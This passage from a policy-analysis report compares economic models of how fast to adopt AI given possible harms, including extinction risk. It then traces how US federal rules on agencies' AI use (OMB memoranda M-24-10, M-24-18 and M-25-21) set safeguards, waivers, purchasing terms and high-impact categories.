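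Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, happens after 20 years on average. A sector that adopts the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage is between one and five times the sector's output. On those assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

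A better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large, for two reasons. The damage grows along with the capability, and fast growth makes the future gains so large that a short delay barely reduces them, while a disaster could destroy them. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

The figure of 40 to 60 years does not apply to a benefits office deciding how long to wait for a document reader, because hardly any office software could cause damage worth several times the office's output. The model is more useful for deciding which uses should come first. In it, companies adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the damage to others, and they may also adopt in the wrong order because a dangerous use can be very profitable. A uniform tax slows everyone down but cannot correct the order, while a rule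 that lets low-risk sectors go ahead and holds back high-risk ones until a set date can. This supports sorting uses by their potential for harm, provided that regulators know roughly where the harm lies.

### When harm shows only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning. In his model, a single planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

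Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. The planner weights the periods equally. If the planner could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25%. At 30%, adoption would lose an expected 0.2 per period.

If the planner can instead learn by adopting AI, and reverse the decision if it proves harmful, the first period still brings an expected loss of 0.2. In the second period the planner keeps AI only if it is safe, which has a 70% chance and brings 1, for an expected gain of 0.7. The total is an expected gain of 0.5, so adopting makes sense despite the expected loss in the first period. The same is true for any chance of harm up to 40%. In general the limit is (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period.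 Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the payoffs he sets out, but his qualitative conclusion still holds.

The table shows his results for how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period, compared with a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

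| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only in use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| Research can find harm without use | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans can therefore favour faster adoption without thinking AI any safer than Acemoglu and Lensman do. If harms appear only in use, delaying deployment delays their discovery as well as the benefits. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, which published his article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans accepts that prior testing suits medicines and building materials, which behave much the same inside and outside a laboratory. It works less well when the harm depends on how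 people respond.

Even so, the case for full adoption in Gans's model assumes that learning rises in step with use. That is often wrong for government software. A fault that affects one claim in a hundred is almost certain to occur in a pilot of 1,000 claims, and the agency will find it if someone checks them. Running another million claims would teach the agency little more about the fault and would mostly harm more people. Gans himself, in the newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommended small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Wide use is necessary only to detect harms that appear at scale, such as employers changing how they hire once most applicants use AI.

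People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in a model where a company cannot reverse its adoption and is more willing to take risks than society is. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in, and does not need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, society does at least as well as it would at the cap. They leave open how high the cap should be and who should set it, which are the questions governments argue about.

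### Growth against extinction

The largest possible harm is human extinction, which is irreversible. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.

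He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by that ratio. At first, growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, which multiplied by six gives 6%, so society should continue. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when the ratio reaches ten. If the annual risk were 2%, the 10% growth rate would be below 12% from the beginning, and they should never start.

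How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, society should run AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

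Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, where the extinction risk comes all at once, a society with the higher risk aversion should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to about 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would be 29%, because people would be trading a risk to their lives for more years of life.

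Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both in an analysis of a company developing frontier models. Keeping a powerful model in use adds danger every month, and each step to a stronger model adds more. A pause stops the steps but not the monthly danger, so a pause in which researchers learn nothing only lengthens the exposure. In Gan's main scenario, doing safety research first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

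### Who bears the harm

All of these calculations add up gains and losses as if one person received them. Acemoglu and Lensman model a single representative household that enjoys all the output and suffers all the damage. Gans has one planner weigh total benefit against total harm, and he sets aside the possibility that AI will concentrate economic or political power. Jones notes that the poor would accept more risk than the rich because they have more to gain from growth, but in his model everyone faces the same risk of death.

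A government system may save taxpayers a few cents each while wrongly cutting off benefits to a few hundred families. In the inequality, a dollar saved and a dollar lost count equally, but someone who thinks losses to poor claimants matter more can give them more weight. In the worked example, doubling the weight on the monthly harm has the same effect as doubling the time it takes to notice the harm. Either change raises the saving from testing to $15.4m, which makes testing the better choice.

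Who bears the harm also affects what the agency will choose. If half of the loss falls on people who never complain or sue, the agency may count a saving of only $5.6m from testing and deploy too soon. An official caught in Pahlka's cascade of rigidity may instead ignore the lost benefit, count a cost of only $0.5m and test nearly everything. An agency can correct the first error by compensating people in full, which moves their losses onto its own budget. But this works only if money can repair the harm and the agency finds out whom it has harmed.

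## How the 2023 and 2024 rules managed risk across agencies

The Biden administration set common safeguards for AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such system that did not meet the safeguards by 1 December 2024.

### Biden's instructions to agencies

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Parts of it concerned companies that develop powerful models, while Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to issue guidance. The guidance had to require a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for AI uses that affect rights or safety. OMB also had to list the uses it presumed would affect them.

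OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits* reports that agencies confirmed they had also finished the order's other 150-day tasks. That is a much better record than GAO found for AI requirements in general. However, many of the order's early tasks were to convene a group or write a plan, which is easier than changing how an office works.

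Biden created a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI policy as a whole. His deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its 28 other named members included most of the cabinet. OMB's director chaired a separate council on agencies' own use of AI.

The order also began a hiring drive, partly to find staff to carry it out. The Office of Personnel Management had 60 days to review whether agencies needed authority to hire AI specialists directly, and 90 days to organise a pooled recruitment round for several agencies. It had 180 days to write guidance on hiring for skills, so that applicants without the usual academic background had a better chance. Such guidance might have helped Jack Cable, whom the Pentagon's personnel office rejected over the wording of his CV.

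### One system's path through the rules

Suppose that in 2024 a benefits agency was already using software to score disability claims and recommend which ones to approve. The agency first had to check whether the software counted as AI. Young (2024), then OMB's director, defined this in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Software that learns from past cases counted as AI, however simple it was, but software that only follows rules written by people did not.

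AI in national security systems was exempt because Biden's order left it to a separate memorandum, which he issued in October 2024. Some members of the public feared that agencies would use the exemption to shield AI in policing and immigration. OMB answered in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to 208 public submissions, that federal law limits which systems qualify.

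The benefits agency then listed the software in its annual use case inventory. From 2024, it also had to report whether the use affected rights or safety and, if so, describe the risks and how it was managing them.

AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organisation, and the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

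OMB attached two lists of 14 purposes each that it presumed to affect safety or rights, which made it harder for an agency to argue that a software recommendation was only one factor among many. The safety list included running dams and power grids, moving vehicles and detecting weapons. The rights list included predicting reoffending, assessing asylum seekers, screening tenants and deciding who is eligible for critical government services. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. The disability software would therefore be presumed rights-impacting even if a human examiner made every final decision.

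Even for a harmless tool, the chief AI officer could set the presumption aside only after a written risk assessment of that particular system and its setting. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to send OMB the reasons within 30 days.

The table summarises the minimum practices.

| | All rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | Extra duties for rights-impacting AI |
|---|---|---|
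| Before use | Assess the impact; test in realistic conditions; get a review from someone outside the development team | Check for discrimination and reduce it; consult affected communities |
| During use | Monitor performance; review risks at least once a year; deal with new risks; train operators; keep human oversight; inform the public | Monitor for discrimination; notify people of adverse decisions; offer human review; offer an opt-out |

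In its impact assessment, the benefits agency had to state what it expected to gain, such as shorter waits, and how it would measure this. It also had to examine how the software might fail and whether the data behind it suited the task. Young told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully" outweighed its risks. This standard is stricter than the calculation in the previous section, where any net gain is enough. The agency also had to test the software in conditions as close as possible to real use, and Young encouraged agencies to use closely monitored pilots for the final stages of testing.

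Because the disability software affected rights, the agency also had to compare its accuracy across demographic groups and check whether it could be using another attribute as a stand-in for race or age. If the agency could not deal adequately with a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the software for decisions. Commenters had pointed out that agencies struggle to collect demographic data, so OMB focused the final version on data that agencies could readily get.

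When the software contributed to a denial, the agency had to tell the claimant and, where practicable, let a person reconsider the case. Claimants could also ask for a human instead of the AI where practicable. Chief AI officers could waive the duty to offer a human if that alternative would be less fair, which partly addressed Stanford RegLab's point that the existing process may be more biased than the software.

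An agency that could not comply in time had two ways to keep a system running. It could ask OMB before 15 October 2024 for an extension of up to one year, explaining how it would limit the risks in the meantime. Or its chief AI officer could waive a particular safeguard, without OMB's approval, if the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. M-24-10 already contained the second ground, although Langevin treats it as a more permissive standard that arrived in 2025. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

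An agency without an extension or waiver had to switch off any non-compliant system on 1 December 2024 and leave it off until the system complied. OMB had moved the deadline back four months from the draft's 1 August after many commenters called that date too soon. Some commenters also wanted OMB to make agencies' funding depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that. The memorandum gave the public no enforceable rights. Enforcement therefore depended on agencies reporting their own failures and on OMB following up.

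These rules were fully in force for four months before OMB replaced M-24-10, so a system with a one-year extension never had to comply with them.

### Who coordinated the work

Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, who at the largest agencies had to be a senior executive. Besides managing risks, the officer had to promote AI's benefits by "advocating within their agency and to the public." The Trump White House was therefore stressing an existing duty when it called the officers "AI advocates" in 2025. Some commenters thought officers had too much discretion over waivers and wanted OMB to limit or abolish the waivers. OMB instead made officers confirm every waiver annually and publish a summary of the reasons.

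The largest agencies also needed an AI governance board, with members responsible for technology, privacy, civil rights, budgets, purchasing and other matters. The agency's second-in-command had to chair it, so that disputes between offices reached someone who could settle them. But the full board only had to meet twice a year, too seldom to examine individual systems.

Across agencies, the Chief AI Officers Council shared templates, testing methods and lessons from failures. OMB wrote the common rules and collected the inventories, waivers and compliance plans. It decided on extensions but did not approve individual systems. Biden's order had left out independent regulatory agencies, but OMB applied the rules to them because, as Young explained in a footnote, the 2020 statute covers them.

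Friedler (2026) calls the memorandum's guidance binding on agencies, but one commenter doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using AI. OMB replied that the AI in Government Act, the Advancing American AI Act, and its older powers over federal information technology supported such an order.

### Instructions to use more AI

Biden's order directed the government to "remove bureaucratic obstacles" to safe AI, a phrase that would also fit Trump's policy. It discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It directed them to offer staff secure generative AI tools, at least for experiments and routine low-risk work. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, had 90 days to work out how to prioritize these tools in security approvals for cloud services.

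In M-24-10, Young advised agencies to give AI developers enough computing power, share data more widely and adapt security approvals to AI. Agencies also had to publish the code of their custom-built AI, with exceptions for security, privacy and other risks. The largest agencies had a year to publish a strategy for removing barriers to using AI. The deadline was in March 2025, after Biden had left office.

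Some commenters thought OMB was pushing AI too hard. They asked it to make agencies finish the preliminary work in Biden's order before removing barriers to AI, especially in health care. OMB refused because promoting innovation was a core aim of the memorandum. But OMB wrote most of its advice on barriers as things agencies "should" do, whereas it made the safeguards a "must" and ordered agencies to stop using AI that did not meet them. An official short of time had good reason to work on the safeguards first. This difference shows the priorities of 2024 better than the memorandum's general statements, which give innovation and risk similar weight.

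### What M-24-18 added on purchasing

An agency cannot check the AI it buys for bias, or explain its decisions to claimants, if the vendor withholds the necessary information. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), also known as memorandum M-24-18, addressed this problem and relied on the government's purchasing power. Federal agencies spend over $750 billion a year, and in 2023 they bought more than $100 billion of information technology, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

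OMB released M-24-18 on 3 October 2024. Agencies had until 1 November to find their existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to make them comply. Vendors had to supply whatever an agency needed to apply M-24-10, which could include accuracy figures for different groups and the origin of the training data. Agencies that evaluated a product independently had to use their own test data and keep it from the vendor where practicable, so that the vendor could not tune the product to the test. Where practicable, contracts also had to require vendors to report serious failures promptly, normally within 72 hours.

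Other terms protected agencies against lock-in, which happens when changing vendors becomes too expensive. For example, vendors had to train agency staff and provide the documentation a competitor would need to take over. Agencies also had to bar vendors from training AI on government data without consent.

For AI that affected neither rights nor safety, M-24-18 applied only to contracts that agencies put out to bid or renewed from late March 2025 onward. OMB replaced M-24-18 less than two weeks later, on 3 April (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*).

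### Criticism and defence

Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford RegLab, thought the draft of M-24-10 admirable in many respects but warned that parts of it could tie innovation up "in red tape" (Nextgov/FCW, *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption*, 2023). He and the other signatories of the RegLab letter objected to putting simple tools through the full set of checks but welcomed the chief AI officers, technical hiring and testing in real conditions (Stanford Law School, *Policy Experts from SLS’s RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB*).

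OMB revised its definitions and lists in response to comments like these. The final rights list covers decisions about access to, eligibility for and withdrawal of critical services, and a few related purposes such as fraud detection. A tool that only converts paper forms into text would probably fall outside it. But the phrase "significantly influence" left some cases unclear. OMB gave the example of software that summarises text, which needs different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications. A summary of an application that leaves out a diagnosis may well influence the outcome.

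The two categories also overlapped. Both lists include medical diagnosis, treatment decisions and several other health uses, in identical words. The safety label added no duties for these uses, because rights-impacting AI already had to meet every safeguard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, later told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a single category would probably be "significantly easier" for agencies. The gain is probably modest, because agencies still have to decide whether a use is serious enough to need safeguards, which is usually the harder question.

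Other complaints concerned paperwork. Some commenters argued that nobody could fully document the vast datasets behind some models, and that trying might expose trade secrets. OMB agreed to accept a sufficient description from the vendor when an agency could not get the data itself. Commenters also suggested that vendors should fill in one form for all agencies, or get approval through the existing security programme for cloud services. OMB promised shared templates but rejected central approval, because the risk depends on how an agency uses a product. That reason is sound, but it meant that each agency using the same model for risky decisions had to make its own assessment.

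Langevin writes that agencies and vendors also found it hard to work out from the AI rules and the general purchasing rules when an assessment should happen during a purchase. M-24-10 required the assessment and the test before use, not before the agency signed a contract, so an agency might pay for a system and then learn that it could not use it. M-24-18 reduced this risk by bringing AI and privacy experts into the planning of purchases, but it did not set a single point in the purchasing process for the assessment.

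The research institute Data & Society defended the draft in its *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023), calling the procedures "achievable and necessary" and praising the rule that agencies could not use a system that failed to meet them. Other commenters thought the draft too weak and wanted OMB to ban some uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB declined because it wanted agencies to be able to use AI wherever they could manage the risks. The case that the procedures were necessary was fairly strong for decisions such as benefit denials, where people cannot turn to another provider. It was less certain that they were achievable, since agencies had not yet tried them and many commenters doubted that agencies could meet the first deadline.

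## What the 2025 orders removed, kept and added

Between January and July 2025, the Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order, reviewed what agencies had done under it, replaced OMB's memorandum and published a plan for wider adoption. It dropped most of the specific duties on discrimination and notice but kept the chief AI officers, inventories, waivers and safeguards for consequential uses. It also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI.

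### From revocation to review

Revoking EO 14110 did not in itself require agencies to change how they used AI. In his 20 January order, Trump left the follow-up to the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, who had to review what agencies had done under all 78 revoked orders and memoranda.

M-24-10 stayed in force, but Young had defined its terms "equity", "underserved communities" and "algorithmic discrimination" by reference to EO 14091, a Biden order on racial equity that Trump revoked on the same day. Trump also told agency heads to take immediate steps to end diversity, equity and inclusion policies. For ten weeks, chief AI officers therefore had one instruction to promote equity in AI governance and another that conflicted with it.

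EO 14179, published in the Federal Register on 31 January, assigned the separate AI review to Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security. If agency heads could not immediately suspend, revise or rescind an action that hindered the new policy, they had to offer every exemption that existing rules allowed. The obvious exemptions in M-24-10 were waivers, and each still needed a written risk assessment.

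In EO 14179, Trump gave OMB until 24 March to revise its two AI memoranda, and OMB finished ten days late. His advisers had until 22 July to send him an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July. The order set no deadlines for other agencies and did not tell any agency to adopt AI.

### What agencies had to do, and by when

Russell Vought, OMB's director, set the deadlines for agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April.

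| Duty | Deadline under M-25-21 | Deadline under M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or appoint a chief AI officer | 60 days (2 June 2025) | 60 days |
| Convene an AI governance board (largest agencies) | 90 days (2 July 2025) | 60 days |
| Publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI (largest agencies) | 180 days (30 September 2025) | 365 days |
| Publish a compliance plan | 180 days (30 September 2025) | 180 days |
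| Update internal policies on computing, data, cybersecurity and privacy | 270 days (29 December 2025) | None |
| Write a policy on generative AI | 270 days (29 December 2025) | None |
| Apply the safeguards | 365 days (3 April 2026) | 248 days |

The first deadline was easy to meet, since at least 57 agencies already had a chief AI officer. The Trump administration reversed the order of the later ones. Agencies under Biden had to apply the safeguards four months before their strategy for removing barriers was due, whereas under Trump the strategy was due six months before the safeguards.

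In the strategy, an agency had to list its most important current and planned uses of AI, assess how ready it was to expand them, and plan for computing power, data, staff, investment and risk management. M-24-10 had already required most of this in a strategy due by 28 March 2025, six days before Vought replaced the memo. He dropped Young's requirement for a plan to check whether AI served the agency's equity goals and civil rights commitments. Most agencies published their strategies and compliance plans in September and October, according to Langevin.

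Vought also kept the requirement that agencies share the code of their custom-built AI across the government, so that one agency can reuse what another has paid for. The requirement covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and applies whether an agency wrote the code or bought it, with the same exceptions as before. But agencies now have to publish the code outside government only "where practicable", a qualification that M-24-10 did not contain. Young had told agencies to release AI datasets publicly whenever the federal open-data statute required it. Vought told them to list the datasets in their data inventories if the statute required that, though the statute itself still applies.

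M-25-21 also changed who approves AI. Agencies must let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of using it, and Vought encouraged them to choose whoever is responsible for the programme's results. For a high-impact use, meaning one that needs the safeguards, that official signs the impact assessment. Vought dropped Young's rule that agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. A similar test remains in Trump's 2020 order, which Vought told agencies to follow.

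This change partly addresses Pahlka's complaint that officials risk less by blocking a project than by approving it. A programme manager who needs faster claims processing has a reason to approve a project, but may be too eager to do so. A reviewer from outside the development team must therefore record any concerns, and the manager must receive them before signing, but the reviewer has no veto.

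### The Action Plan's chapter on government

Trump's advisers went beyond agencies' own rules in America's AI Action Plan. One chapter, "Accelerate AI Adoption in Government", concerns federal agencies. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led work on the plan and oversees how agencies carry it out. The committee also mentions more than 10,000 public comments.

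The chapter made recommendations and set no new deadlines for agencies. As CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, points out, the plan's key proposals are only proposals and rely on tools the executive branch already has. OMB was to lead much of the work on government adoption. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported on two of its tasks:

- a talent exchange, through which agencies could quickly lend specialists such as data scientists to one another
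- a purchasing "toolbox", run by the General Services Administration (GSA), from which any agency could choose among several AI models

Under the plan, OMB was also to bring together agencies that deal heavily with the public so that they could pilot AI, according to *Total Policy Actions*, an online list of the plan's tasks.

Another recommendation was to formalise the Chief AI Officers Council as the main place for agencies to coordinate. Vought had already given it that role in April and set 2 July as the deadline for convening it. He had to re-establish the council because Biden's version depended on the revoked order. It now expires in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. The federal chief information officer chairs it, according to the CAIO Council's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* page.

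Some of the plan's recommendations soon led to working services. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try generative AI tools without building their own systems or paying a fee. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, a July 2026 review, lists USAi among the main results of the plan's first year and suggests that attention might now shift from launching initiatives to measuring outcomes.

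The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, praises OMB for "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". But a separate chapter on AI in the wider economy says large organisations adopt AI slowly for several reasons, including distrust, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some organisations need clearer rules before they will adopt AI.

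### Which barriers an order can remove

In the White House announcement of OMB's M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's widening adoption gap largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The 2025 texts also treat restricted data and a shortage of skills as barriers. These barriers have different causes, and a president can remove only some of them by order.

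The executive branch can most easily remove the layers of approval and repeated reviews that it created itself. Vought told agencies to delegate decisions, use existing committees where possible and streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. He also told them to reuse assessments of how well an AI system performs. If one department has already measured a translation tool's accuracy, another can start from those results, although it still has to consider how its own staff would use the tool.

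But M-25-21 kept the separate security authorisation that government information systems need. Vought specified that accepting the risks of an AI use does not replace this authorisation. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) describes the "time-consuming and expensive authorization process" as one of the biggest hurdles to federal AI adoption. A manager could therefore approve an AI tool in a day and still wait months to use it. GSA has begun to automate part of the process for commercial cloud services.

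Slow purchasing is harder to fix by memorandum. OMB used M-25-22, the companion memorandum on purchasing, to tell agencies how to buy AI. But Brookings notes that binding contractors usually requires changing the Federal Acquisition Regulation or an agency's own purchasing rules. The executive branch can do this without Congress, but not with a single instruction from the president.

Access to data depends partly on statute. An agency can standardise its file formats or publish a catalogue of its datasets on its own, but it cannot waive a privacy law. Removing one barrier to access also requires writing more rules. A 2018 statute on confidential statistics required OMB to issue regulations making it easier for statistical agencies to use other agencies' data, and seven years later the Action Plan still listed some of them as work to do.

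Building skills mostly takes money and time. Trump made EO 14179 "subject to the availability of appropriations", and Vought told agencies to allocate suitable resources without giving them any. Training can help existing staff, and a talent exchange can move data scientists to where they are most needed, but it does not increase their total number. Brookings found that AI job postings dropped after the 2025 staff cuts, which suggests that the administration was adding to the skills shortage.

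### The two memoranda compared

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance AI while managing its risks, especially to rights and safety | Accelerate AI use while keeping safeguards and public trust |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Standard for coverage | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects; listed uses also count if AI significantly influences the outcome | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, including for listed uses |
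| Discrimination | Test for differences between groups; reduce harmful ones; monitor; stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe data on protected groups, effects on civil rights and plans to reduce harm; monitor for possible violations of civil rights law where feasible |
| Notice and choice | Tell people about the AI and about adverse decisions; offer an opt-out where practicable | No general duty to notify individuals or offer an opt-out; offer human review and appeal when appropriate |
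| Waivers | Chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same grounds and same decision-maker; limited pilots are exempt without a waiver |
| Central oversight | OMB receives inventories, compliance plans, waivers and every decision that a listed use is not covered | OMB receives inventories, compliance plans and waivers; it can ask for decisions that a listed use is not covered |
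| Chief AI officer | Promotes AI and manages its risks; alone decides that a listed use is not covered | Promotes AI and oversees risk processes; other officials can decide that a listed use is not covered, but the officer can overrule them |

Most rows support Brookings's view that policy was largely continuous. Vought kept the main offices and reports, and he kept the grounds for a waiver word for word. There was more continuity on waivers than Brookings's analysts noticed. They thought public disclosure was an explicit new requirement, but Young had already told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver. They also misdated M-25-21 to 15 April, which put their safeguards deadline twelve days too late.

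However, Brookings's comparison omits the changes to discrimination testing, individual notice and opt-outs, where M-25-21 differs most from its predecessor. For example, an agency that uses software to score disability claims must still describe the software's likely effects on civil rights, but no longer has to compare its accuracy across demographic groups. A rejected claimant can still get a human review and appeal where appropriate, but may never learn that AI was involved and so not know what to challenge.

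Data problems had hampered agencies' earlier racial equity studies, so supporters of the change could argue that agencies would have struggled to do the comparison properly. That is a reason to make the test more practical or give agencies more time. It does not explain why Vought also dropped the duty to notify people, which requires no demographic data.

Some of the shift was in emphasis rather than in what officials were allowed to do. Young had mostly advised agencies to remove barriers, but Vought wrote that they "must remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and told them to keep their own risk policies to the minimum number of requirements needed for trustworthy use. The law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) records that the White House titled the accompanying fact sheet "Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use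 and Procurement". Both memoranda left officials free to add tests beyond the required ones, but an official who did so in 2025 would have had to explain the decision more fully.

### Agencies with unequal capacity

Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, argues that M-25-21 gives agencies more responsibility for designing their own controls, even though some have far fewer specialists than others. She worries that people could get weaker protection simply because they depend on a small agency.

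She compares four agencies' arrangements. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and a team at GSA reviews potentially high-impact uses. The Labor Department assigns each use a risk category with an assessment form. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, was still working out how to issue and track waivers, although it did not expect to need any.

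The contrast is plausible, but Langevin picked these agencies as illustrations and does not compare their performance with 2024. The smallest might have been just as unprepared under M-24-10, which also left assessments and waivers to agencies. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required under major federal AI policies could be verified. Nearly half of agencies had not published their required inventories. Those failures came before either memorandum, so M-25-21 did not create the unequal capacity among agencies.

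Where M-25-21 shifted responsibility, it often moved it down within agencies. For example, a programme office might conclude that its disability software is not a principal basis for decisions and so needs no safeguards. Only the chief AI officer could make that judgement under M-24-10, but M-25-21 lets another official make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency must still publish a summary. A chief AI officer with a capable team can examine the decision and reverse it, but one without staff may file the notice without reviewing it.

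Langevin's argument is stronger here than on some of the safeguards. For example, she describes a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment, but Vought still requires ongoing monitoring. He did remove the rule that people must review each system at least once a year.

Vought also loosened the requirements for chief AI officers. Young had let agencies give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, but at the largest agencies AI had to be a primary part of that person's role. Vought still allowed such appointments but dropped that requirement. At smaller agencies, he lowered the minimum rank by one federal pay grade, from 15 to 14. This makes the post easier to fill, but a more junior officer may find it harder to stop a project that senior colleagues want.

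Langevin reports that some chief AI officers are career officials with dedicated staff, while others are temporary or combine the job with unrelated duties. Both memoranda require "significant expertise in AI", but neither defines it or sets a minimum number of staff. OMB could add a staffing standard without Congress, but an agency that couldn't afford to meet it would need a larger budget or have to move staff from other work.

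## Which uses of AI count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, an agency has to apply the minimum safeguards only to high-impact AI. The label also affects how much the public can learn about a system, because OMB asks agencies about testing, impact assessments and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

### The definition and the presumed categories

AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions. Its output must serve as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

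- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

Vought took most of this from the two definitions in M-24-10, but he left out harm to the environment, which Young had counted as a safety impact.

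He also listed 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include controlling the safety functions of infrastructure, moving robots and vehicles, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants and limiting the reach of protected speech. The government benefits category covers applications, continued eligibility, penalties and fraud detection. The federal employment category ranges from screening applicants to dismissing staff.

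Several purposes on Young's lists are missing from Vought's, such as detecting emotions, monitoring students, protecting the integrity of elections and advising on child custody. An agency must still apply the safeguards to these uses if they meet the definition of high-impact, but it has to recognize for itself that they do.

An agency can still decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The responsible official should first look at what the AI produces and what could go wrong, then notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer tracks these decisions centrally and can reverse them, and the agency publishes a summary of each.

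Under Vought's definition, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the safeguards just by having someone sign off on the output.

### What changed in the wording

Both memoranda use the phrase "a principal basis" in their definitions, and neither defines it. Young's memorandum used "control or significantly influence" only as a lower bar for presuming that a listed use needed safeguards. Brookings describes the 2025 change as a move from that wording to AI that is "the principal basis" for outcomes, although Young's definition already included "a principal basis".

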